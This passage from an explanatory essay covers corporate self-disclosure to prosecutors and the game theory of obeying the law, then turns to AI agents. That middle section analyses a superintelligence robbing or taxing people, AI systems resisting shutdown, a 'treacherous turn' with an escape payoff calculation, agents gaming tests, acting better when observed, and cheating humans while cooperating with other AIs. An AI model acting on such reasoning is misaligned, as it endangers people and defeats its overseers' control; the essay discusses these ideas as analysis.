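A company may also lose its licences and public contracts. In the United States, an agency can suspend a contractor on the basis of an indictment alone. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost no business left. Steptoe observes that in sanctions and export control cases, such collateral consequences can exceed the penalty.

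### Confessing to prosecutors

A company that reports its own misconduct may avoid much of this. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice has had a leniency program since 1978. White & Case (2026) explain that companies reporting other offenses could for a long time only hope for lenient treatment under general memoranda on corporate prosecution. On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first disclosure policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. McDonald's October memorandum left the policy in force, and law firms were still advising clients under it in November.

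Two National Law Review articles describe the policy's three parts. *The DOJ's First "Near-Miss" Resolution* covers the first two, and *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) covers the third.

| Part | What the company does | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| I | Discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and puts things right, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution, but it gives up its gains and compensates victims |
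| II | Cooperates and puts things right, but its good-faith report falls short of the definition, or aggravating circumstances call for a criminal resolution | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, no outside monitor, and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the guideline range |
| III | Does not qualify for the first two parts | The prosecutor decides, and can reduce the fine by at most 50 percent |

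To count as voluntary, a disclosure must reach prosecutors promptly, before they know of the misconduct and before there is an imminent threat of discovery. An exception applies when an employee has already gone to the Justice Department. The company can still escape prosecution if it reports the misconduct within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal complaint, according to National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026).

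Under the policy, prosecutors also consider a company's past offenses. Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy with Broader Reach* (2026) notes that aggravating circumstances include a criminal resolution within the last five years, or an earlier one for similar misconduct. A company can therefore lose leniency for a second offense because of its first, much as a violation moves a firm to Harrington's watched list.

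Whether confessing is in a company's interest depends on q, the chance that prosecutors will otherwise discover the crime. For example, a company's managers might discover that it earned $10 million from bribes. If the company discloses this under Part I, it gives up the $10 million and spends $3 million on an investigation, for a total of $13 million. If it stays silent and prosecutors find out, it also pays a $20 million fine and loses contracts worth $7 million, for a total of $40 million. Silence is cheaper on average if q is below 13/40, or about 33 percent. Under Part II, a company that confessed would also pay a fine of between $5 million and $10 million. Even if it kept its contracts, silence would be cheaper up to a q of between 45 and 58 percent, depending on the fine. With no leniency, confessing would cost the full $40 million, and no selfish company would do it.

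Offending and then confessing is not profitable under the policy, because the company must hand back its gains and pay for the investigation. A company might do better by waiting to see whether discovery becomes likely, but if it waits too long, its report no longer counts as voluntary.

The law firm Steptoe thinks the chance of discovery varies greatly by type of offense. It considers discovery close to certain for false claims on government money, historically much less likely for foreign bribery, and somewhere in between for national security cases. It also expects the chance to rise as artificial intelligence helps regulators and whistleblowers search old records. These are the judgments of a firm that advises companies on whether to confess, but they suggest that the same policy could make confession sensible for one offense and foolish for another.

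Fraud usually needs several people, and they do not all have the same interests. Simpson Thacher's *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Health Care Fraud Priorities And Self-Disclosure Considerations* (2026) reports that the Fraud Division now offers whistleblowers $10,000 to $30,000 up front for tips that lead to criminal charges. Every employee who knows of a fraud therefore has a reason to report it before the company does. The company, in turn, has a reason to give up the managers responsible, so a manager who breaks the law to benefit his company cannot count on it to protect him. The Justice Department says it rewards companies for disclosure partly so that it can pursue guilty individuals quickly.

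So far, prosecutors have rewarded companies that came forward. One week after announcing the policy, the department declined to prosecute Balt, a medical device maker that had disclosed bribes to a physician at a French hospital and gave up its gains. Bosch also escaped prosecution after cooperating over improper exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* gives its payment as $36 million. Extreme Networks, which had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer, paid about $976,000 in the first settlement under Part II. Keeping such promises is in prosecutors' own interest, since breaking one would discourage the next company from confessing, and the policy commits them to publishing every decision not to prosecute. There is no way to know how many companies stayed silent and were never caught.

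A promise from one enforcer may not bind another. In October 2026 the Justice Department and the health department's inspector general agreed to accept a single disclosure of criminal health-care fraud. Legal 500's *DOJ, HHS-OIG Streamline Healthcare Fraud Self-Disclosures, But Leave Civil FCA Exposure Unaddressed* (2026) points out that the agreement does not cover civil suits for false claims. A company could disclose fraud, avoid criminal charges and still face a very costly civil suit over the same facts.

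### When enforcers hold back

Becker asked how many offenses a society should leave unpunished, given what it costs to catch offenders. In the mid-1960s, American police and courts spent about $2,000 for each person arrested for a major felony. If fines cost nothing to collect and offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy in his model is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums. But few offenders could pay such fines, and an enforcer with a realistic budget will leave some offenses profitable. A self-interested agent that can tell which ones has no legal reason to avoid them.

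Enforcers' priorities also change. IBTimes UK's *The DOJ Is Pulling Back From Corporate Crime Cases* (2026) describes a retreat from corporate prosecutions. The Fraud Division has grown, but National Law Review's *Justice Department Issues Memorandum Outlining Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that its roughly 500 attorneys and staff were to come from other parts of the department and from federal prosecutors' offices. Greater attention to fraud against the government may therefore leave less for other corporate crime. McDonald also told his prosecutors to "firmly guard against overbroad corporate enforcement".

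A company whose business lies outside the new priorities would still be taking a risk by breaking the law, because a later administration with different priorities could prosecute it. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, and longer for some frauds.

Companies can also influence the people who enforce the law against them. An inspector who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to go easy on it, and a regulator who meets the same managers for years may come to see their problems as they do. The cooperative relationship that Scholz recommended makes such influence more likely. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized the danger and proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, so that those groups could object. For a large company facing an expected penalty of 100 every year, even an expensive campaign to weaken enforcement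 may cost less than complying.

Some companies are hard to punish because their failure would hurt other people. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined the agreements that let American companies avoid conviction, and found that prosecutors charged no individual employees in about two thirds of them. Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee in 2013 that the size of some financial institutions made it difficult to prosecute them. Suppose a penalty of 1,000 would close a bank and ruin its depositors, so prosecutors settle for 200. If the bank would also lose 190 in trade when caught, the smaller penalty raises the chance of discovery needed to deter a gain of 100 from 8.4 percent to about 26 percent.

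Under settlements of this kind, many of the companies in Garrett's study paid large fines and had to change how they operated. But a bank that expects to settle still has a weaker legal reason to comply than a small firm that expects a conviction, so deterring it depends more on customers and investors.

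## Unequal power and the dispute over artificial agents

A bank that is too big to prosecute can still lose customers if it breaks the law. But an agent might be so powerful that neither courts nor customers could hurt it, so it would have nothing to lose by breaking the law. Philosophers noticed this limit on self-interested reasons to obey the law long before anyone proposed building such an agent. The dispute over artificial agents is largely about whether the limit would apply to them.

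### Creatures too weak to resist

Hobbes's reply to the Foole assumes that nobody can survive without allies. He argues in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal in the state of nature, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. But if any man had irresistible power, Hobbes wrote, there would be no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he pleased.

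In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice and they could own no property. Hume saw people's relation to animals this way. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to see their relation to Native Americans the same way, and to abandon both justice and humanity.

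Hume's creatures still have some protection, because most people dislike cruelty. A purely self-interested agent has no such feelings, so it would treat them well only if doing so served its goals. But those who can't fight back may still have something to withhold. The grain merchant's customers could not defeat her in a fight, but they deter her from cheating because they can take their business elsewhere.

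### Why the strong sometimes hold back

The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a bandit who settles down and rules it. Suppose a village would harvest 100 sacks of grain if nobody took any, and farmers grow one sack less for every percentage point of the harvest they expect to lose. A ruler who takes 90 percent gets 9 of the 10 sacks they grow. If he takes half, he gets 25 of 50, the most he can get year after year. He also has a reason to dig a ditch that adds 10 sacks to the harvest if it costs him less than 5 sacks, because he takes half of the extra grain. Olson called this stake in the total output an "encompassing interest".

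Once the farmers have planted, the ruler could seize all 50 sacks, but they would plant nothing after that. Taking 25 every year is better for him only if he cares enough about the future, with a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.5. A ruler who expects a rival to overthrow him next year does better to seize everything, as a roving bandit would.

Peter Leeson, another economist, studied how people dealt with roving bandits. In west central Africa before colonial rule, traders from nearer the coast led armed caravans into the interior, and many of the communities they visited were too weak to resist them. In Leeson's account, these communities kept few goods in store, so there was little to steal. A caravan that wanted ivory or rubber had to pay in advance and come back later for the goods. This credit also gave the traders a reason to keep the producers alive and protect them from other bandits,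 since the producers had to survive to repay it.

Olson's ruler and Leeson's traders both restrain themselves because they need the weaker party's future work. The ruler wants the villagers to keep planting, and the traders want goods that nobody has produced yet. These reasons hold even if neither fears punishment.

### Thompson's model of a superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies both ideas to an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. He assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare and has a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. To make them, it needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal.

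In the simplest version of the model, people can still punish the system, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The table adds illustrative figures to Thompson's payoffs for a system that values the zinc at 100 and can buy it for 60.

| What happens | System gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| The system buys the zinc | 40 | 20 |
| It steals the zinc and people do nothing | 100 | −60 |
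| It steals the zinc, and people take it back and punish the system | −50 | −30 |

People lose 60 if they ignore the theft and 30 if they punish it, so they will punish it. The system expects this, so it buys the zinc. If people lost 80 by punishing the theft, they would do nothing and the system would steal. The outcome depends on whether people would carry out their threat, not on whether the system cares about them.

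Thompson assumes that people always trace a theft. If they traced only some thefts, the system would buy the zinc instead of stealing it only when the probability of discovery was at least 40 percent. The model also implies that people would tolerate small thefts. If punishing the system costs people 30, a system that steals 20 at a time can expect to go unpunished, unless people punish small thefts to deter later ones.

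Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals in other places. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the system steals everything, it gets 100 at once, but people leave and it gets only, say, 50 in each later period. If it takes less, which Thompson calls skimming, people stay and it gets 70 every period. It skims if δ is at least

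(100 − 70)/(100 − 50) = 0.6.

This is the threshold for traders in a repeated game. The gain from breach, g, is the extra 30 the system gets now by stealing everything, and the value of continued dealings, v, is the 20 it then loses in each later period. The system can ignore the threat that people will leave if they cannot move or rival systems collude.

A single system may control everything, leaving people with nowhere to go. Thompson thinks it would then behave like Olson's ruler and tax people rather than take everything, since they would produce less if they lost everything. With the same payoffs, the threshold for δ is again 0.6. The system might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. But once they had produced the extra zinc, only its interest in later periods could give it a reason to keep to the limit.

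His last case is a system that meets people only once. They protect themselves as Leeson's producers did, by keeping little zinc in store and offering to make more if the system pays in advance. The system can accept or spend its time on something else. If buying zinc is worth 40 to it and its best alternative is worth 30, it accepts as long as it values later delivery at least three quarters as much as immediate delivery.

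Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold together:

- people cannot credibly punish the system;
- they cannot leave for a rival;
- the system cares little about the future.

He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on the probability that there is a next period. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months may therefore have a low δ, even if its files are kept indefinitely.

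Thompson's conclusion is more about catastrophe than about law. In the exit and taxation cases, the system never buys the zinc, because taking 70 is always better than earning 40 by trade. Instead, it steals at a rate that people can sustain. Thompson accepts that taxation could amount to slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food and health care only if they increased what the slaves produced. Only the threat of punishment and the offer of credit lead the system to pay people for what it takes.

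The credit case also leaves out some of what a very strong agent could do. After paying in advance, it might take the payment back, unless people had already consumed it. It might also threaten to hurt people unless they produced what it could not steal, such as zinc that had not yet been mined.

### Whether people would still be worth robbing

Thompson's cases all depend on the assumption that the system wants something people produce. He defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage, which says that a party that is better at everything can still gain by buying from a less productive one. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either zinc worth 10 or spacecraft designs worth 1,000, while an hour of human work produces zinc worth 1. The system could make zinc worth 1 in a tenth of an hour, but it would give up designs worth 100. It would be better off paying a person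 anything less than 100 to make the zinc.

The argument works only if computing time is scarce. If the system can cheaply build another computer to make the zinc, it no longer has to choose between making zinc and making spacecraft. People would then earn no more for making zinc than the extra computer costs to build and run, which may not be enough to feed them.

Comparative advantage also shows only that both parties can gain by trading what they own, not that the stronger party should let the weaker one keep what it owns. People occupy land and use energy that the system could put to other uses. If taxing people brings in 70 a year, and machines on the same land would bring in 85 but cost 200 to install, the system must weigh 200 now against an extra 15 in every later year. At δ = 0.9, the extra income is worth 135 today, so the system keeps the people. At δ = 0.95, it is worth 285, so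 the system replaces them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it would lead the system to get rid of them.

The same point applies to his threshold. If the system can use what it has stolen to produce zinc itself, it loses less later by stealing everything. Raising its income after the theft from 50 to 60 raises the threshold for δ from 0.6 to 0.75. At 70, no amount of patience is enough to deter it, because the system loses nothing by driving people away. A fourth condition is therefore that people's output remains worth having.

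A system that wanted nothing people produce might still harm them, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to stop worse harms. But they could pay it only with something it wanted. Paying for restraint also rewards threats, since a system that had been paid once could threaten the same harm again.

Nobody knows how long human work would keep its value. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems will be able to make mutually beneficial bargains for much longer than many expect, partly because people may remain better at some valuable tasks. That would postpone the problem, perhaps for a long time, but a self-interested system would have to reconsider whether to obey the law once people were no longer better at any of those tasks.

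### The case for a shared law

One position in the dispute is that sharing laws with powerful machines matters more than sharing values with them. Someone choosing a country to move to usually asks whether they could earn a living there and whether the law would protect them from theft and violence, not whether its inhabitants want the same things from life. As long as machines are not much more capable than people, both could prosper under a law that protected their trade. Once people had little left to sell, they would depend on the machines to respect their property, like foreigners living on their savings. Proponents hope that machines would need property law to keep peace among themselves and would apply the same law to people.

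A related argument is that even an agent with a bizarre goal usually does better within the law. A system of roughly human ability that wants to make paperclips risks being switched off if it steals wire, and it can't make paperclips while it is off. If the law lets it own property, it can buy wire and run a factory openly. The argument does not cover an agent that values stealing for its own sake, but few goals are like that.

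Such an agent might still break some laws. Owning property may help it make more paperclips, but it could make still more by also breaking the law whenever it was unlikely to be caught, as Hume's sensible knave would. For example, it might own a factory legally but lie about what the factory dumped in the river.

Salib and Goldstein use a prisoner's dilemma to argue for giving AI systems legal rights. If an AI system's goals conflict with people's, people will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system will resist because neither would help it reach its goals. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first, even though both would be better off at peace.

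Some argue that threatening to punish an AI system that already expects people to switch it off would not help, because punishment deters only agents that can avoid it by obeying. If the system thinks there is a 90 percent chance that people will switch it off however well it behaves, the threat of switching off lawbreakers can raise that risk by only 10 percentage points.

Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AI systems only a right not to be switched off, because people could not credibly promise to respect it. In some versions of the conflict, even a credible promise would not be enough to prevent an attack. Such a right also benefits the system only at people's expense.

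Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But they could make many small bargains, in which people might provide computing power in return for a cancer drug. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end all future bargains. Salib and Goldstein compare this to trade between countries, which they say makes war less likely, and note that the law already gives corporations the same rights.

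The rights help because they give the system future trade to lose, which it would not have if it could own nothing and expected to be switched off tomorrow. The proposal is most convincing for systems that might lose a fight. A system that is sure to win would compare the profits from trade with what it could gain by seizing everything people own. Peace would then depend, as in Thompson's model, on whether the system is patient and whether human output stays worth having.

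### A law that leaves people out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* rejects the hope that AI systems would protect human property in order to protect their own. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They doubt there would be many separate superintelligences in need of law. A single system might gain control before any rival could catch up, or several might merge or jointly build a successor to pursue all their goals.

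Even if there were many AI systems, they could agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief among his neighbors. Similarly, one AI system might see another take people's land and still trust it to keep bargains with AI systems. The damage to reputation depends on what observers infer from a breach, and they may not infer that they are at risk if the victim belongs to a group they never expected anyone to protect.

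If Anyone Builds It also asks the reader to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its people to obey the mice's decisions. Nobody can say exactly how this arrangement would end, but it is easy to predict that people would soon hold the power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that human ownership of most of the Earth would be just as unstable in a world of superintelligences.

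The comparison with hens is weaker while people and AI systems depend on the same institutions. If both hold shares in the same companies and borrow from the same banks, a system that seizes all human property may ruin other AI systems too. Those systems' owners and creditors would have reason to object, and might worry about which group would lose its property next. But AI systems could still exclude humans, because the line between humans and machines is easy to draw and the systems that gained could compensate those that lost.

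Another argument is that today's strongest AI system has an interest in a rule that protects the weak, because it will be weak compared with its successors. But such a rule could protect outdated machines without protecting people. It would also work only if the successors kept it once they were strong enough to break it.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a bargain with a system that people can still shut down. They let the system become superintelligent, and in return it promises to spend part of its resources on giving them a good future. Once it is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, so it has no more practical reason to keep its word than the merchant on her last voyage who already has the buyer's money.

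Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a system might be able to bind itself, but they think people could not tell whether it had. It might be lying, or it might be wrong about how it will reason once it is more intelligent. AI systems may be better at judging one another, because they can inspect each other's programs. Researchers at the institute wrote a simple program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. They proved that two FairBots cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, including when they are written in different programming languages.

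FairBot resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer and also needs a partner whose disposition it can read. AI systems might read each other's dispositions easily and seldom mistake a cheat for a cooperator. People trying to read an AI system would be in a much worse position, like the buyer who knows the merchant only from a letter. A system could then keep every promise to other AI systems and still cheat people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a system to a used-car dealer who is honest only with customers who are mechanics.

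Their argument is strongest against relying on promises a system makes before it becomes too powerful to punish. It applies less to systems that never gain that much power, or that must keep dealing with people who can punish them. How much it matters in practice depends on how far and how suddenly AI systems outgrow human control, which game theory cannot settle.

### Finding someone to punish

Even a weak AI system may be hard to deter, because it is unclear whom to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents tell the householder that the house has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody will admit to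 running the one that approved the connection. Although the breach has been discovered, the chance of tracing it to the AI agent responsible is close to zero.

They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and punishing her alone will not deter either twin. The law has to treat them as two agents in the first situation and one in the second.

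Copies of an AI system could each care only about their own task, or they could all share a goal. A copy that cares only about its own task, and will stop running when the task is done, has no later periods in which to suffer a loss. If all the copies share a goal, shutting one down barely hinders the others, which continue to pursue it. To deter the system, the law has to impose a loss on whatever has the goal, and that entity has to last long enough for the loss to matter to it.

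Punishing the human user or developer is not always enough. Arbel and colleagues point out that it would be odd if the law could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by one of its employees but could not punish the employee. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the murder more easily than anyone else, by not committing it. An AI agent also makes many decisions that its user never sees, and checking all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

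Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every act on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, so a victim could trace the act to the A-corp and its human owners. The owners would initially give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other systems.

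AI systems need money, energy and computing power whatever their goals are, and an A-corp would hold these resources for them. If a manager gave control to a system with different goals, that system might spend everything on its own project. Managers would therefore have a reason to choose and audit their systems carefully, and A-corps with careless managers would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have fairly stable and coherent goals. Even if no system inside it cared about the law, such an A-corp would take care not to harm people because paying damages would leave it less to spend on its goals.

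The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime and would move to wherever regulation was weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require A-corps to meet certain rules before buying computing power or selling in American markets. They doubt enough people would adopt the scheme voluntarily.

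An A-corp can lose only what it has, so it may be unable to pay a large fine. It might also move its assets to an accomplice before breaking the law. The proposal therefore needs rules about minimum assets and fraudulent transfers, much like those for ordinary companies.

A worse problem is a system that obeys the law only until it is strong enough to stop. Researchers call this a "treacherous turn", and Arbel and colleagues include it among the objections to their proposal. Suppose an A-corp has assets worth 100 and expects future profits with a present value of 190. A plan to escape all legal control would gain it 1,000 if it succeeded and cost it all 290 if it failed. The A-corp should try the plan when its chance of success reaches about 22 percent. Until then, it has good reason to behave perfectly, so its good record is weak evidence of what it will do later.

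Making the A-corp richer gives it more to lose, but also lets it buy computing power that makes success more likely. If it owned 1,000 instead of 100, it would need a 54 percent chance of success before the same plan was worthwhile. Property gives the A-corp a reason to obey only while courts can take it away, so the proposal depends on keeping A-corps weaker than the courts.

### Building in obedience

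Kolt doubts that sanctions will be enough to control AI agents. Developers and users may not want to build agents that a court can disable, since they would lose money if it disabled one. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat of being disabled might not deter it, because its motives may be very different from those of a person or a company.

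The alternative is to design AI agents to follow the law whether or not anyone would punish them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for this in the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, and Kolt develops the idea using Hart's philosophy of law. Hart distinguished people who only predict what will happen if they break a rule from those who use the rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. He called the second attitude the "internal point of view". An agent with this attitude would give weight to the law itself, so it would no longer be purely self-interested.

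Such an agent would obey even when it was unobserved, about to shut down or too strong to punish, and so had little or no self-interested reason to. Kolt thinks it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. He cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined telling an AI system to make as much profit as it legally could. Schneier expected it to find ways around the rules that people might never notice.

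Nobody yet knows how to give an agent this attitude reliably. Kolt observes that getting AI agents to follow instructions is already difficult, and that they tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing what its designers wanted. An agent might therefore learn to avoid obvious violations while committing hidden ones. It may also behave better when it can tell that people are testing it. It is then hard to tell from its behavior whether an agent respects the law or is waiting for a safe opportunity to break it.

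One response is to use AI systems to check other AI systems for violations of the law. Another is to require developers to put the law first in the documents they use to shape an agent's behavior. Kolt notes that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" listed in the document that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that governments could in principle require all such documents to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest.

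The law may also be a poor guide for machines. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Designers could avoid deciding whether a machine has a mind by telling it not to do anything that would be illegal for a human. But billions of agents might each make small, lawful decisions that together do great harm, and an agent designed only to obey the law would have no reason to stop.

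Agents designed to be lawful still need incentives to obey the law. If a developer tries to build a lawful agent and fails without noticing, the prospect of losing property or trade may still restrain the agent. AI could also make enforcement more effective by catching violations that human inspectors miss. Kolt warns that a government able to punish every infraction could also suppress civil disobedience and other resistance to unjust laws.

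Enforcement and design both become less useful if AI agents help to write the law. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency so that it, or other AI agents, can trade more freely. The agent could then obey those rules perfectly without giving anything up.

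## Experiments on reputation and repeated dealing

The models of repeated dealing assume that agents calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. Experimenters have tested whether real people respond to the loss of future business as the models predict, usually by paying students small sums to play the games the models describe.

### Imitating an indefinite future

Experimenters cannot keep people trading forever, but they can prevent them from knowing which round will be the last. After each round, play continues with a fixed, announced probability. For a risk-neutral player, this probability acts as the discount factor, δ. At 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. When the match ends, the players get new partners and start again. Players seem to understand the rule. When asked how long they expected matches to last, they guessed 3.81 rounds on average where the right answer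 was 4, and 1.96 where it was 2.

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced this method in 1978, found only a modest effect. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.105 to 0.895 increased the share of players who complied in the first round from 19 to 36 percent. But their subjects played only one match at each probability, against a programmed opponent.

Later experimenters let people play many matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the results of 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. The table gives their estimates of how many players comply in the first round of a match. The payoffs are equivalent to those of the crate game, except that cheating a complier yields 4 instead of 5.

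| Match | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long their dealings will continue. With experience, they learn to breach when the dealings will be short and comply when they will be long. The estimates for the fifteenth match are less certain because fewer than half the subjects played that many matches.

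The theoretical threshold for compliance also predicts behavior fairly well. By the seventh match, 14 percent of players complied in games where δ was too low for compliance to be an equilibrium, and 49 percent complied in games where δ was high enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, conclude that experienced players keep complying only if compliance can be an equilibrium.

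### Why meeting the threshold is not enough

Even above the threshold, about half the players breached in the first round. Complying above the threshold is worthwhile with a partner who will comply until someone cheats him, but a player who is unsure about his partner must also consider what he loses if he complies and his partner cheats.

Suppose each trader in the original crate game either plays the grim trigger or always breaches. At δ = 0.5, which just meets the threshold, a trader should comply only if he is certain the other plays the grim trigger. The minimum probability he must assign to this falls to 50 percent at δ = 0.6, 20 percent at 0.75, and about 6 percent at 0.9.

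Dal Bó and Fréchette find that compliance is common only where players need little confidence that the other player will comply. In the seventh match, 56 percent complied in games that required a confidence of 50 percent or less, and 16 percent in the rest. They compare two experiments that both continued with probability 0.875, far above the threshold. In one, players needed to be only 5 percent confident, and 86 percent complied. In the other, cheating was slightly more profitable and the loss from complying when the other player cheated was about ten times as large. Players there needed to be 35 percent confident, and only about a third complied.

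Players' confidence that others will comply comes partly from experience. A player whose last partner started by complying was 12 percentage points more likely to comply in the next match, usually with a different partner. So groups playing the same game may become mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on how their first few matches went.

The players who complied usually did so conditionally. Most subjects' choices fit one of three strategies: always breaching, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. A selfish agent could lose by cheating players who used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, but would gain nothing by being honest with those who always breached.

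### Mistaken reports and changing partners

People can keep complying even when they are somewhat unsure what a partner did. Masaki Aoyagi and colleagues gave players a report of their partner's choice that was wrong one time in ten, and each round had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. Late in the sessions, 65 percent of players complied in the first round when the reports were accurate. When the reports contained errors, 61 percent complied if each player saw only his own report, and 73 percent if both saw both reports. Players adapted to the errors by waiting for two or three bad reports before punishing. This keeps honest partners together, but it also lets a cheat's first offense go unpunished.

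Changing partners reduces compliance much more. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, people in groups of six or 14 changed partners every round without learning who their partners were. The payoffs and the chance of another round were high enough that Kandori's contagion could have supported universal compliance, but after a little experience people complied about as rarely as in a single exchange. People who played the same game in fixed pairs kept complying.

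Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more compliance in anonymous groups of four. But their payoffs were unusually favorable to compliance, and about a third of their subjects seemed to comply whatever others did, so those subjects did not punish breaches. These experiments give a selfish merchant in a large port little reason to fear that one breach will start a general collapse in compliance.

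Camera and Casari also let some groups of four see which members had complied and which had breached. In the second round, 89 percent of players complied with a new partner who had complied with someone else in the first round, and 62 percent complied with a new partner who had breached. Players who kept the same partner complied 96 percent of the time if that partner had complied with them and 40 percent of the time if that partner had breached. Bystanders therefore punished breaches about half as strongly as victims did.

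### Buyers and sellers without a court

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, studied a market in which nobody enforced promises about quality. When buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, long-term relationships formed without the experimenters arranging them. Buyers made most of their offers privately to particular sellers, shared the gains from trade equally with them, and dropped those who delivered poor quality. Quality was much lower in a comparison market where buyers could not recognize sellers. The equal split left sellers a profit worth protecting, like the margin in Klein and Leffler's model, which helps explain why the threat of being dropped worked.

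Most buyers on the internet have no such history with a seller and must rely on what others report. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested how well reports can replace personal experience. Students played 30 rounds, taking turns as buyer and seller. A buyer could pay 35 cents for an item worth 50 cents to him. The seller could then ship it at a cost of 20 cents or keep the money and ship nothing, so he gained 20 cents by breaching.

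There were three markets of 48 students each. In the first, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about a seller's past. In the second, buyers also met each seller only once but could see whether that seller had shipped each earlier order. In the third, the same two people traded throughout.

| Market | Share of buyers who paid |
|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 37% |
| Strangers with records | 56% |
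| Fixed partners | 83% |

Records of sellers' past conduct nearly tripled the number of completed trades. Buyers paid 65 percent of the time if the seller had shipped his last order and 33 percent if he had not. This distinction made sense, since buying yielded an average of 40 cents when the seller had shipped his last order and 17 cents when he had not, while a buyer who kept his money had 35 cents.

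Cheating could still be profitable despite a bad record. An honest sale earned the seller 15 cents, so when a bad record cut his chance of a sale from 65 to 33 percent, he lost about 5 cents for each later turn as a seller. At these average rates, he lost money overall by cheating only if the bad record reduced his sales for more than four turns.

Fixed partners still completed 1.8 times as many trades as strangers with records, although game theory predicts no difference when buyers have the same information. One of the two explanations Bolton and colleagues offer is that the first buyer to try a seller with no record takes the risk, while later buyers learn from the result. In the market with records, buying from such a seller yielded only 31 cents on average, less than not buying.

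Buyers were also less willing to pay a seller who had shipped his last order if a different seller had cheated them on their own last purchase. They paid him 58 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when their last purchase had arrived. An honest seller therefore loses some sales because other sellers cheat, and some of the benefit of his own honesty goes to his rivals.

### Ratings and new names

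The records in this experiment were always complete and true. Real ratings depend on people who have little reason to provide them, and Bolton and colleagues cite research in which eBay users left feedback after only about half of their transactions. If only half of cheated buyers complain, a seller's chance of getting a bad mark for each breach is halved. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010) found that feedback also becomes less accurate when traders respond to each other's ratings. For example, a buyer who expects a bad rating in return may not complain. They also found that changing how feedback flows through the system can make ratings more accurate and increase trust.

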